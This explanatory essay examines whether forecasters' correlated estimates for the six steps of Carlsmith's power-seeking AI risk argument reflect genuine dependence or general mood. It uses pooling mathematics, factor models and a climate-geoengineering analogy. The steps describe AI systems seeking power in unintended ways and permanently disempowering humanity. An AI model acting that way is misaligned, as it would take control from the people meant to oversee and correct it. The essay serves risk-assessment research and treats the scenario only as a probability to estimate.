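# Whether forecasters' correlated estimates for the steps of AI risk reflect real dependence or general mood

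## The argument in steps and the pattern in people's answers

People who worry that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a global catastrophe often break their argument into steps, all of which must hold for the catastrophe to happen. A forecaster can give each step a probability and multiply them to estimate the overall risk. Two people who disagree about the total can then look for the step where their estimates differ. Some writers on AI risk suspect, however, that people seldom disagree about only one step, because someone who gives one step a high or low probability tends to do the same for the others. A sound understanding of how the steps depend on each other could produce that pattern, but so could general optimism or pessimism about AI, or the way surveys recruit people and record their answers.

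### Six steps to catastrophe

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out six claims about what will happen by 2070. They concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they model the world well enough to represent how gaining power over people would affect their chances of achieving those objectives. Power is useful for almost any objective, so a system whose objectives differ from what its makers intended might have reason to seize it. Here, a system is "aligned" if it does not seek power in unintended ways in any situation it actually meets in use.

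The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the argument, gave the six claims short names in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). The table combines those names with Carlsmith's probabilities. Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Claim | Carlsmith's estimate, 2021 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possibility | Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
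| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Power-seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Disempowerment | The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
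| 6. Catastrophe | This loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5%. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that skip a step, for example if someone builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He put his total above 10% in a note he added in May 2022.

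These are historical figures, and the first is the most out of date. Carlsmith reported in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) that in May 2023 a panel of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy on short-run questions, put that step at 80%. AI has since progressed faster than specialists expected. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best AI model would complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The best figure then was about five hours. By early March the estimate for a new model was about 12 hours, with wide error bars, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she called her forecast much too conservative. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported from evaluations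 of public models that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The same month Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive during 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

The first step is far less contested than it was in 2021, though Thorstad still lists doubts about technical feasibility by 2070 among the ways to resist the argument. Most of the disagreement worth studying now probably concerns the later steps in the table.

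### Conditional probability

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. A commuter may have a 10% chance of being late on an ordinary morning and a 90% chance given that the railway has cancelled her train. If P(B | A) stands for the probability of B given A, the probability of both is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

All of Carlsmith's figures after the first are of this kind. His 40% for alignment difficulty applies to a world in which dangerous systems are feasible and people have strong incentives to build them. For six steps the rule extends to

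P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5).

The rule works even if the steps depend on each other, as long as the forecaster takes the earlier steps as given when estimating each one, which is harder than it sounds. Thorstad restates the six claims without these conditions, and multiplying the probabilities for that version would generally give the right overall probability only if the steps were independent.

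An appendix to Carlsmith's report contains a small example of *dependence between events*, in which one step's happening makes another more likely within one person's model of the world. When he recast the argument in three steps, leaving out the one about incentives, his probability for alignment difficulty fell from 40% to 35%, because a flawed system is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy where incentives are weak. Combined with his 80% for incentives, the two figures imply a probability of about 15% where strong incentives are missing (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%), though these numbers are rough.

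*Correlation across forecasters* is different from dependence between steps, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose Anna gives 80% to step 3 and 80% to step 5, while Ben gives 20% to each. If most people resemble Anna or Ben, answers to the two steps correlate across the group. This does not show that Anna or Ben thinks step 3 makes step 5 more likely, because both answered step 5 on the assumption that step 3 had happened, and neither said what they would expect if it had not.

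### The suspected pattern

In *Against a General Factor of Doom*, Heninger (2022) listed nine questions that bear on AI catastrophe, including how soon advanced AI will arrive, how hard it is to teach a machine values, and how hard it is to enforce good rules on AI research. His "vague impression" was that many people's answers to these questions correlate, but he said he had no good evidence for it.

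*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) later found a similar pattern in a survey of 111 AI experts, who rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Those who thought future AIs would be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that people could simply turn off a misbehaving system and that talk of catastrophic risk was overstated. Field describes two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. This result is only loosely related to the correlation between forecasters' estimates, because the respondents gave no probabilities and weren't asked to assume one statement was true before judging the next. Some of the statements are also nearly opposites (that catastrophic risks are overstated, and that researchers should be concerned about them), so a link between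 the answers to those is unsurprising.

The source of the pattern matters because it determines whether a person's six estimates count as six judgments or as something closer to one. If the estimates all express a single attitude, the same error enters every step of the multiplication, whereas errors in separate judgments can offset each other.

When Carlsmith put low-end estimates into his six steps, the total came to about 1%, and with high-end estimates it came to about 40%. Sampling each step's value from a range narrowed the spread somewhat, as expected, because a low draw on one step can offset a high draw on another. He added that this procedure misses some kinds of correlation. A forecaster whose doubts about the six steps all rise and fall together should expect a spread closer to the full 1% to 40%.

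### What could produce it

One possible explanation is a *shared driver*, a fact about the world that would make several steps more likely at once. A surveyor who believes a house has bad foundations has good reason to expect cracked walls, sticking doors and a large repair bill. The difficulty of alignment could be a shared driver in the AI argument. Carlsmith thought that an adequate response to escalating failures would probably have to deal with their causes, and he named the difficulty of alignment as one. If so, a forecaster who thinks alignment is extremely hard has grounds for giving a high probability to step 5 as well as step 3. Two people could then disagree about nearly every step because they disagree about one fact, even if both reason well.

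Another possible explanation, less flattering to forecasters, is the *halo effect*. The psychologist Edward Thorndike coined the term for the way a judgment of one feature, or of the whole, influences judgments of other features. For example, a diner who is charmed by the waiter thinks better of the soup. Similarly, a forecaster who finds AI alarming in general might find each step a little more plausible than the evidence warrants. Such an overall feeling about a subject is a *general outlook*, or mood.

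Carlsmith noticed a similar pattern in his own estimates. He wrote that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations were salient to him. In March 2022 he told an audience that he could reach 40% or higher in some moods (*Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*). These remarks are about his total estimate, so they don't show whether his estimates for all six steps moved. Not every such swing is an error, since a consideration that happens to come to mind may be a good one.

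Unlike a passing mood, some people's optimism lasts for years and extends to everything from the weather to medical tests. Psychologists call this tendency *dispositional optimism* and measure it by questionnaire. If it influences people's answers about AI, it should also show up in their answers about unrelated matters.

*Motivated reasoning* means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion that one wants or needs to hold. For example, the owner of an expensive new car might read the good reviews closely and skim the bad ones. Motives could bias estimates of AI risk in either direction, since an engineer may own shares in an AI company and a campaigner may have spent ten years warning against one. But someone who wants a low total needs a low estimate for only one of the six steps and can give high estimates for the other five, while someone who wants a high total needs high estimates for all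 six. So a motive to reach a particular total would by itself explain uniformly high estimates better than uniformly low ones.

People's estimates may also reflect how they use the scale. A *response style* is a habit of using a scale in the same way whatever the question, like that of a hotel guest who gives four stars to the bed, the breakfast and the view. Such habits can greatly affect the total when six probabilities are multiplied. A person who answers 50% for every step ends at 1.6%, and a person who answers 90% ends at 53%, even if neither has thought much about any particular step. Carlsmith had a related worry that people may be reluctant to give very high probabilities to anything, in which case each additional step lowers the total. Someone who never answers above 80% can reach at most 26% over six steps.

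One way to check whether a forecaster tends to favor high numbers is to reword the steps so that a high number means safety. Carlsmith did this, and his probabilities for the reworded steps were the exact complements of the originals (35% that such systems will not be feasible, 60% that alignment will not be so hard, and so on). But he had set out to make his numbers consistent, and he doubted that the exercise did much to prevent bias.

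The last explanation, *selection*, concerns who answers at all. The guests who fill in a hotel's feedback form are mostly the delighted and the furious, so their ratings of food, service and comfort seem more closely related than they would if every guest replied. Something similar could happen with AI risk. Field emailed 1,090 people and about one in ten replied. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, and their views differed greatly from everyone else's. On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57 out of 5, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Pooling groups that differ on many questions produces correlations between those questions, even if the answers are unrelated within each group.

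Selection can also happen earlier, when people choose what to study. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) raises the possibility that people who are too pessimistic about catastrophes in general are more likely to seek out the subject and so become experts on it. Carlsmith similarly wrote that he and the people he talked to most about these issues were heavily selected for concern about them.

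Several of these explanations can apply to the same person. A gloomy student might take up AI risk because it suits her temperament, learn a well-argued case that alignment is hard, and build a career that would be awkward to abandon if the case failed. Disposition, selection, a shared driver and motive would then all contribute to her high estimates, and she might be unable to say how much each contributed. An outside observer would have even less evidence. When Carlsmith explained in March 2022 why his total had risen, he said he had become more worried, especially about steps two to five. Either a new view of one underlying fact or a darker outlook could have raised his estimates for all four.

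## What correlated answers can and cannot show

Anna's and Ben's answers were correlated, but this didn't show whether either of them thought the steps depended on each other. Two imaginary panels illustrate that a larger group's answers can be strongly correlated without any dependence, or uncorrelated despite strong dependence.

### Correlation without dependence, and the reverse

In a hypothetical panel of 100 forecasters, half give 90% to each of the six steps and half give 30%. They all regard the steps as independent, so each would give the same figure for step 5 whether or not step 3 had happened. Their answers are still perfectly correlated across the panel, because a forecaster's answer to one step is enough to predict the other five.

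Each member of a different panel gives the first step a 50% chance, and gives the second 95% if the first happens and 5% if it does not. These estimates imply very strong dependence between the two steps, but the members all give the same answers, so there is no variation from which to calculate a correlation. If they misremember their figures slightly, and each slip is unrelated to the others, the answers will vary a little, but the correlation across forecasters will still be close to zero.

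A survey can therefore miss important dependence. *What are the odds?* (2025) discusses a model of AI risk in which four layers protect humanity from catastrophe. If some layers always fail together, the model may include four layers where only two exist. If every forecaster on a panel overlooked this, the correlations between their estimates would not reveal it.

### Two averages of the same answers

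There are two ways to get a single number from the panel of two camps. One is to multiply each person's six answers and then average the products. The product is 0.9⁶, or 53%, for the pessimistic camp and 0.3⁶, or 0.07%, for the optimistic camp, so the average is 26.6%. The other is to average the answers to each step first, which gives 60% every time, and then multiply those averages to get 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. The two estimates differ almost sixfold, though they use the same 600 answers. On the real panel behind Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay that combined survey answers to Carlsmith's six steps, the gap was less than twofold.

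The reason is easier to see with two steps. The pessimists' chance of both is 81% and the optimists' is 9%, which average to 45%. Multiplying the two averages gives only 36%. The missing nine points are a covariance, which for two events is the chance that both happen minus the product of their separate chances. The law of total covariance splits it into two parts:

cov(X, Y) = E[cov(X, Y | Z)] + cov(E[X | Z], E[Y | Z]).

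Here X is 1 if the first step happens and 0 if it doesn't, Y does the same for the second step, Z says which camp is right, and E stands for an average. The first part is the dependence that each camp sees between the steps, averaged over the camps. It is zero, because both camps think the steps are independent. The second part measures how far the camps' probabilities move together. The pessimists are 0.3 above the average of 0.6 on both steps and the optimists are 0.3 below it on both, so this part equals

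½ × (0.3 × 0.3) + ½ × (−0.3 × −0.3) = 0.09.

Adding 0.09 to 0.36 gives 0.45, so the average chance of both steps is 45%. If the people who gave 90% to the first step had given 30% to the second, and the other camp had given 30% to the first and 90% to the second, the second part of the sum would have been −0.09 and the average would have been 27%.

So the averaged forecast contains a dependence that no panellist believes in. In 1977 Robert Laddaga called this a serious defect of averaging. Lehrer and Wagner (1983), in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue*, replied with a theorem about what avoiding it would require. The theorem assumes that a group's probability for each possible outcome depends only on its members' probabilities for that outcome, and that an outcome to which everyone gives zero gets zero. With three or more outcomes, only a weighted average meets both conditions.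 If the group must also treat two propositions as independent whenever all its members do, as Laddaga demanded, the only rule left is to adopt one member's probabilities and ignore the rest.

The panel of two camps shows why. If the pessimists get weight w and the optimists get 1 − w, the covariance between two steps is w(1 − w) × 0.36, which is zero only if one camp gets all the weight.

Lehrer and Wagner gave up Laddaga's demand because independence is often an accident of the numbers. Suppose a punter gives four horses chances of 1/9, 2/9, 4/9 and 2/9. The chance that the first or second horse wins is 1/3, and the chance that the second or third wins is 2/3. Both statements are true only if the second horse wins, which has a chance of 2/9. That is the product of 1/3 and 2/3, so the statements are independent, but the punter has no reason to care. This reply works less well for the steps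 of an argument, because a forecaster may have thought hard about whether the difficulty of alignment bears on humanity's ability to recover, and concluded that it doesn't. Lehrer and Wagner allow in a note that independence can matter, for example in repeated trials, and that averaging may then produce "puzzling anomalies".

The six step estimates are meant to be conditional probabilities, and averaging also distorts these. The two camps' answers to the second step average 60%, whether or not the first has happened. But in the averaged forecast, the first step has a probability of 60% and both steps together 45%, so the probability of the second given the first is 45/60, or 75%. It is higher because the first step happening would be evidence for the pessimists' view over the optimists', so the pessimists' answer gets more weight. Continuing in this way gives 60%, 75%, 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%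 for the six steps, and their product is 26.6%.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a known inconsistency of weighted averages: updating each expert's view and then averaging gives a different result from averaging first and then updating. Logarithmic pooling, which averages the logarithms of the experts' probabilities, avoids this problem. However, it can make the pooled chance of "A or B" differ from the sum of the pooled chances of A and of B, even when A and B cannot both happen. No formula avoids both problems. Some statisticians don't mind this, because a pooled forecast isn't any person's belief and doesn't have to behave like one.

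### Mood or rival models

The choice between 4.7% and 26.6% depends on why the camps disagree. Suppose first that they hold rival models of the world, which an outsider finds equally credible. In one model each of the six steps has a 90% chance, and in the other each has a 30% chance. The outsider's probability for all six steps should then be 26.6%, because whichever model is right is right about every step.

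A reader made the same point with coins in the online discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*. Someone flips a fair coin, and the result decides whether a second coin has a 99% or a 1% chance of landing heads. The second coin's overall chance of heads is 50%, the ordinary average of the two. Another example in the discussion is a bet that wins $80 or loses $20, with a chance of winning that is either 1% or 49%. If those are equally likely, the overall chance of winning is 25% and the bet is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds, a popular way to combine forecasts, gives a chance of about 9%, and anyone who relied on that figure would mistakenly turn down the bet.

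Nuclear engineers have to deal with the same arithmetic. The US NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009), a manual from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on estimating the risk of accidents, considers a system that fails only if two identical valves both fail to open. An engineer who is unsure how reliable such valves are is unsure about both in the same way. If they are worse than expected, both are worse. The average chance that both fail is therefore

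E(X²) = E(X)² + variance of X,

where X is the unknown failure probability of one valve. In the manual's example the average of X is 1.5 in a thousand. Squaring that gives about 2.3 in a million, but the correct figure is 6.0 in a million, 2.7 times as high. The error grows when more than two such parts must fail together, or when the engineer is less sure of the failure rate. No valve has to affect the other for any of this to happen, because the link lies in what the engineer doesn't know.

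Now suppose instead that the camps have seen the same evidence, that it supports 60% for each step, and that half the panel is in a gloomy mood and half in a cheerful one. The gloomy forecasters add 30 points to every answer and the cheerful ones subtract 30. Averaging the answers to each step cancels the moods and recovers 60%, so multiplying those averages gives 4.7%, the estimate the evidence supports. Averaging the forecasters' totals does not cancel the moods, because gloom raises a person's total from 4.7% to 53%, while cheer can't lower it by more than 4.7 points.

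That supports the lower figure only if the moods balance. Five gloomy panellists for every cheerful one would raise the average at every step. The result also depends on the scale on which moods balance. They might shift people's *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p, by equal amounts up and down. The log-odds of 90% and 30% average to those of 66%, and six steps at 66% each give a combined probability of 8.5%.

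Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, describe a procedure that can also lead to the lower figure, without assuming that mood affects anyone's answers. A group first sets its probabilities for the basic claims, called premises. It then calculates the chance of a combination such as "rain and heat" from those probabilities and an estimate of how the premises are correlated. The group could get that estimate by pooling the correlations in its members' own models. On the panel of two camps, every member's correlation is zero, so the pooled one would presumably be zero too, and the group would arrive at 4.7%. This procedure preserves the members' views on dependence but leaves out the possibility that their disagreement is evidence of real uncertainty about the world. That omission is serious if the camps hold rival models.

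Forecasters' disagreement probably reflects both real dependence and general mood. Suppose half of the gap is mood, so that without it the pessimists would give 75% to each step and the optimists 45%. The average of the two groups' products is then 9.3%, compared with 4.7% if the whole gap is mood and 26.6% if none of it is. An analyst therefore needs to know how much of the gap is mood to decide which total to believe.

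### One number for each person

Statisticians have a standard description of a group whose members lean high or low across many questions, the *one-factor model*. Applied to the steps, it reads

log-odds of an answer = step average + loading × personal factor + noise.

The step average is how likely people in general think the step is, in log-odds. The personal factor is a single number for each forecaster that stays the same across all six steps. The loading is how strongly that number affects answers to a particular step, and the noise is whatever remains. In log-odds, 50% is 0, and values equally far above and below 0 correspond to probabilities that add up to 100%. If a step has an average of 0 and a loading of 1, a forecaster with a factor of +1 answers 73% and one with a factor of −1 answers 27%.

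The two camps fit this model perfectly, with no noise. Every step has an average of 0.67 and a loading of 1.52, and the factor is +1 for the pessimists and −1 for the optimists. This fit doesn't help to decide between mood and rival models, because both explanations give the same equation with the same numbers.

In *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues fitted a version of the same equation to geopolitical forecasts by 241 people who had answered nearly all of 133 questions. Each question had two possible outcomes, and the researchers took the probability a forecaster had given to the one that occurred and applied a transformation very similar to log-odds. A high factor therefore meant that a person tended to be right, and they called it ability. The outcomes for alignment difficulty and human disempowerment aren't known yet, so nobody can score those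 answers this way, and a factor in them measures only a tendency to give high answers.

The one-factor model can at least fail. It implies that the covariance between the answers to two steps, after conversion to log-odds, is the product of their loadings (if the personal factor has a variance of 1). Six steps have 15 pairs, and six loadings must account for all of them. In particular, any four steps should satisfy the *tetrad equation*,

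cov(1,2) × cov(3,4) = cov(1,4) × cov(2,3).

For example, with loadings of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the left side is 0.48 × 0.20 and the right side is 0.32 × 0.30, and both equal 0.096. If answers from a large panel clearly broke this rule, a single factor could not explain them.

Passing the test proves much less. As the lecture notes in Carnegie Mellon's *Factor Analysis* (2010) recount, Charles Spearman found in 1904 that schoolchildren's grades in different subjects roughly obeyed the tetrad equation, and he concluded that a single general intelligence must exist. The notes call this inference "logically fallacious", because other models imply the same equation. (Later and larger sets of tests didn't obey it anyway.)

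One such model is a panel split into two equal camps. The covariance between two steps is then a quarter of the product of the camps' differences on those steps, so the tetrad equation holds. A researcher might report a smooth scale from optimism to pessimism even though nobody is in the middle.

A less obvious explanation for the correlation involves no general attitude. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed that each mental test draws on a sample of many separate abilities, and that tests correlate because their samples overlap. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* notes that this produces the same patterns as factor models. The same could happen with AI risk. Suppose people hold 100 small, unrelated beliefs that bear on it, such as beliefs about chip supply, how companies test products and how quickly governments react, and that each step estimate depends equally on a random 50 of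 them. Any two steps will share about 25 beliefs, so their answers will have a correlation of about 0.5. A factor analysis would show a strong general factor, even though no forecaster has a general outlook and no single fact drives the steps.

Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one theory. *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis* (Johnson 2014) treats factor analysis as a clear case of it. Surveying more forecasters would make the estimated loadings more precise, but it wouldn't show what the factor is. To find that out, researchers would need to test a prediction on which the explanations differ.

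### Disagreement along the chain

One such prediction comes from the order of the steps. Each step estimate assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. If the steps share a driver, the fact that earlier steps happened is evidence that the driver is present. In another example from the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, a house buyer hears that homes wired by an electrician named Smith have a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and other homes 1%. If the buyer initially estimates a 10% chance of fire in the first year, those figures imply about an 18% chance that Smith did the wiring. After one fire, that chance rises to 92%, and the chance of another fire the next year is 46%.

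Two people who disagree about the driver will both learn from the earlier steps in this way. Suppose Clara and David agree that each of the six steps has a 90% chance if alignment is very hard and a 20% chance if it isn't, and that nothing else links the steps. They disagree only about how likely it is that alignment is very hard. Clara says 10% and David 50%. Clara's answer to the first step is

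0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 20% = 27%,

and David's, by the same sum, is 55%. Once they assume that the first step has happened, each multiplies the odds that alignment is very hard by 90/20, or 4.5. Clara's probability for it rises from 10% to 33%, which makes her answer to the second step 43%. David's rises from 50% to 82%, and he answers 77%. The table follows them through all six steps, with gaps worked out from unrounded figures.

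| Step | Clara | David | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 55% | 28 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 43% | 77% | 34 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 68% | 87% | 18 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 84% | 89% | 6 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 88% | 90% | 1 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.03 |

By the last step they agree almost completely, but the gap between them widens at first, because a single step is enough to make David fairly sure of the driver while Clara still doubts it. The gap widens for longer among people who all start out sceptical. If the two had started at 1% and 10%, their gaps would have been 6, 20, 37, 30, 12 and 3 points. Disagreement should therefore shrink eventually, but a chain of only two or three steps might be too short to show it.

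If the two forecasters differed only by a constant mood, the gap between them in log-odds would not shrink this way. Suppose David shares Clara's view of the evidence but is gloomier by the same 1.20 in log-odds at every step. Where she answers 84%, he would answer 94% instead of 89%. His lead in percentage points would still fall, from 28 at the first step to about 11 at the fourth, because answers near 100% have little room to differ. That fall could be mistaken for learning, so log-odds are the better measure here.

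The prediction assumes that a single driver affects every step and that Clara and David agree about its effect. If alignment difficulty affected only the first three steps, and a separate fact such as the weakness of governments affected the last three, Clara and David could converge by step 3 and be 28 points apart again at step 4. If Clara thought the driver raised the probability of each step to only 60%, they would both become nearly certain that alignment was very hard but still end up about 30 points apart.

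The assumption most likely to fail is that people take the earlier steps into account. If Clara and David ignore them, they answer 27% and 55% at every step, which is the same constant gap that a general mood would produce. Their totals also come out too low, because multiplying Clara's six answers gives 0.04% instead of 5.3%, and multiplying David's gives 2.8% instead of 26.6%. One participant in the *Dissolving AI Risk* discussion suspected that many survey respondents don't condition enough on the earlier steps, even when the question tells them to. That is a guess about respondents in general, but it is plausible because it is unnatural to imagine five things going wrong before judging the sixth.

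Two people would also produce a constant gap if each were certain about the driver. Someone sure that alignment is very hard would answer 90% at every step, and someone sure that it isn't would answer 20%, because neither would change their mind after learning how the earlier steps turned out. The panel of two camps behaves like this, so its members' estimates would not converge even if their disagreement were entirely about the world.

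A steady gap is therefore weak evidence of mood. A gap that shrinks in log-odds over successive steps would be better evidence of a shared driver, although mood could produce the same pattern if it affected some steps more than others. People may fall back on a general feeling where they have least to go on. If the later steps are the more speculative ones, mood would widen the gap at the same steps where a shared driver should narrow it, and the two effects could mask each other.

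## Whether a consistent view of AI should make the answers correlate

A correlation between forecasters' answers is evidence of mood only if it is stronger than a consistent view of AI would produce by itself. The strength of the correlation a consistent view would produce depends on what the questions are about and which beliefs are good reasons for holding others. People have argued about this mostly without data on AI, using climate science, party politics and the logic of the questions.

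### A surprise about geoengineering

Heninger came to suspect that people answer with a "general factor of doom" after reading a survey of climate experts. Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger had asked climate negotiators and scientists about geoengineering, which Heninger describes as intentionally cooling the planet. They had 723 respondents from 153 countries, according to Future Earth's *How do climate experts think about geoengineering?* (2019). They expected experts who feared severe damage and had lost faith in efforts to cut emissions to be the most open to geoengineering, but found the opposite, as Dannenberg recalled in *The future of geoengineering*.

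Heninger guessed that each expert had first formed an overall sense of how bad climate change is, and that this influenced every answer. He proposed testing this with questions that have no obvious link, such as how much the Asian monsoon would weaken with 1°C of warming and how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040. Fixing the warming at 1°C removes one obvious reason for the answers to correlate, because someone who thinks the planet heats up easily then has no special reason to give a gloomy answer about the monsoon.

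Another result from the same survey is harder to explain by mood alone. Experts who expected heavy damage in their own country were more open to geoengineering. A gloomy person would presumably expect worse damage both at home and worldwide, so if gloom alone drove the answers, both expectations should go with opposition. Gloom may still have had some effect, but something else outweighed it among experts who expected heavy damage at home, perhaps the thought that their own country might need help.

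Readers on the forum LessWrong, where the essay also appeared, suggested explanations that don't involve mood. One, Ape in the coat, argued that experts who find current efforts inadequate usually have a remedy in mind, and that geoengineering competes with it. Another, sanxiyn, objected that no single policy solves climate change. By sanxiyn's figure, closing every coal power station would remove at most 20% of emissions, which leaves plenty for geoengineering to do. Ape in the coat answered that the competition is between whole approaches. On this view, the better geoengineering works, the less important it is to cut emissions, so someone convinced that cuts are vital will naturally doubt geoengineering. That inference is sound only if the person had already considered geoengineering when deciding that cuts were vital.

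A third commenter, Lao Mein, pointed out that opposing something differs from thinking it won't work. Experts who believe geoengineering would work might oppose it the most, because it would take the pressure off governments. Lao Mein labelled this comment "~30% sophistry", but *Determining our climate policy future* (2022) also lists this worry among the grounds for opposition, along with physical risk, cost and technology that isn't ready.

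Other surveys suggest that rivalry explains only part of the opposition. In *Expert perceptions of the viability and importance of solar geoengineering* (2026), 35% of the experts surveyed in India and the United States opposed deploying solar geoengineering, but only 17% opposed removing carbon dioxide from the air. Both could distract governments from cutting emissions, so the difference probably reflects how dangerous the experts think each one is. Merk, Poenitzsch and Rehdanz (2018), in *Do climate engineering experts display moral hazard behaviour*, found that specialists in these technologies wanted to spend at least as much on cutting emissions as other climate experts did. But opponents may worry more about politicians than about specialists.

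In a *New Scientist* survey that the website SRM360 summarised, one in three researchers said that poor progress on emissions had made them more supportive of research into solar geoengineering. These researchers became more interested in one approach as they grew more pessimistic about another, although Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger's pessimists were the less supportive group. So a pattern across people needn't match how any one person's views change.

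Ape in the coat thought that AI researchers also favour one solution, a technical breakthrough in alignment, and are therefore pessimistic about regulation. If preferences worked this way on both sides, people hopeful about alignment research would be gloomy about regulation, and vice versa. With a general factor of doom, the same people would instead be gloomy about both.

### What one picture of AI can explain

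Heninger's nine questions about AI cover a wider range of topics than Carlsmith's six steps. Besides the three already described, four are about how abruptly AI would improve once it reached human level, how fragile good values are, how hard it is to make an AI accept correction, and whether simple failures will come before catastrophic ones. The last two are about how likely extinction is if nobody solves alignment and how hard it is to design good rules for AI research.

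Heninger accepted that answers to some pairs of questions should correlate, and that people would disagree about which pairs. A correlation across all nine questions would surprise him, though he had only an impression that one existed, and he found no sign of it when he spot-checked a survey of machine-learning researchers. He suggested picking an optimistic or pessimistic answer to each question at random, then trying to describe a plausible future that fits them all. If most of the 512 possible combinations make sense, a person can have a consistent view of AI without being optimistic on every question or pessimistic on every question.

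The commenter leogao doubted that most of the answers should be independent, because many of the questions probe the same underlying model from different directions. Leogao's own answers were mostly pessimistic, with three qualified exceptions. Leogao thought that teaching an AI values would not be hard but that the danger lay elsewhere, that good rules would be relatively easy to design but hard to enforce, and that simple failures were already happening but would not change people's minds enough. A detailed model could produce these answers, but so could a fixed conclusion, because someone who had already decided that the danger was great would look for a reason to discount each piece of good news.

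Richard Korzekwa proposed a more useful division. Many worried people, he wrote, picture advanced AI as something that current research will fall into by default, with little warning. This picture gives them reason to expect AI soon, a sudden jump in its abilities, and trouble with both alignment and coordination. But he noticed that people with this picture also tend to hold four other views that it doesn't explain:

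- Warning signs will produce no improvement in behaviour at all.
- Someone will pour resources into advanced AI even in the face of serious efforts to prevent it.
- Narrow AI, which does only specific tasks, has no strategic importance.
- The cost of computing will keep falling at about its usual rate.

A broader belief that aligning anything is difficult, including institutions and civilisations, could explain some of these. Korzekwa still found the case for strong correlations "iffy", though he gave the original picture substantial credence. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who defended other correlations, agreed that these four views should be only mildly related to expectations about how soon and how suddenly advanced AI will arrive.

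If people's answers come from a consistent view of AI, the answers that view explains should correlate strongly with each other and only weakly with the other four. If they come from a general outlook, the correlations should be about equally strong across the whole list. Neither Korzekwa nor Kokotajlo had data to check this.

### When the expected sign is in dispute

Kokotajlo's main objection to Heninger was that people's views on three quantities should be strongly correlated: *timelines* (how soon advanced AI arrives), *takeoff speed* (how fast it improves after that) and the probability of catastrophe. Kokotajlo was surprised that the correlations weren't stronger. If advanced AI is easy to build, it will arrive soon and improve quickly after that. Both make catastrophe more likely, because society has less time to prepare, react and correct mistakes.

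Heninger had cited the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who he said seemed to think that short timelines and fast takeoff are *negatively* correlated. The reason is that in a slow takeoff, AI that is useful but not yet very powerful speeds up research, so advanced AI arrives sooner. Kokotajlo accepted this effect but thought it was weaker than the one he had described. He also recalled Christiano agreeing that it was weaker, so their dispute may be smaller than it looks.

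The two effects can coexist in one group. For example, ten forecasters might be split evenly on whether advanced AI is easy or hard to build. Of the five who think it is easy, four expect a fast takeoff and advanced AI in 6 years, and one expects a slow takeoff and advanced AI in 5 years. Of the five who think it is hard, one expects a fast takeoff and advanced AI in 20 years, and four expect a slow takeoff and advanced AI in 16 years. Among forecasters who agree about the difficulty, those who expect a slow takeoff have shorter timelines. But across all ten, those who expect a fast takeoff have shorter timelines on average, at 8.8 years compared with 13.8.

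The correlation between short timelines and fast takeoff among reasonable people therefore depends on what they disagree about. It would be negative if they disagreed only about takeoff speed, and positive if they disagreed mainly about difficulty. A researcher who measured a correlation of, say, 0.4 could not call it excessive without first establishing what the people in the sample disagreed about.

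Forecasters' timelines can also affect their estimates for Carlsmith's later steps. Those estimates are conditional on powerful AI being possible by 2070, but not on a particular date. A forecaster who imagines such AI arriving in 2028 has more reason to doubt that humanity will be ready than one who imagines it arriving in 2065.

### Clusters of unrelated beliefs

Philosophers writing about politics have made a general version of Heninger's argument. Michael Huemer's *Why people are irrational about politics* argues that irrationality best explains persistent political disagreement. Part of his case is that political beliefs cluster even when they are logically unrelated, meaning that neither would be evidence for or against the other. For example, he says that people who support gun control are much more likely to support abortion rights, though the two views are logically unrelated.

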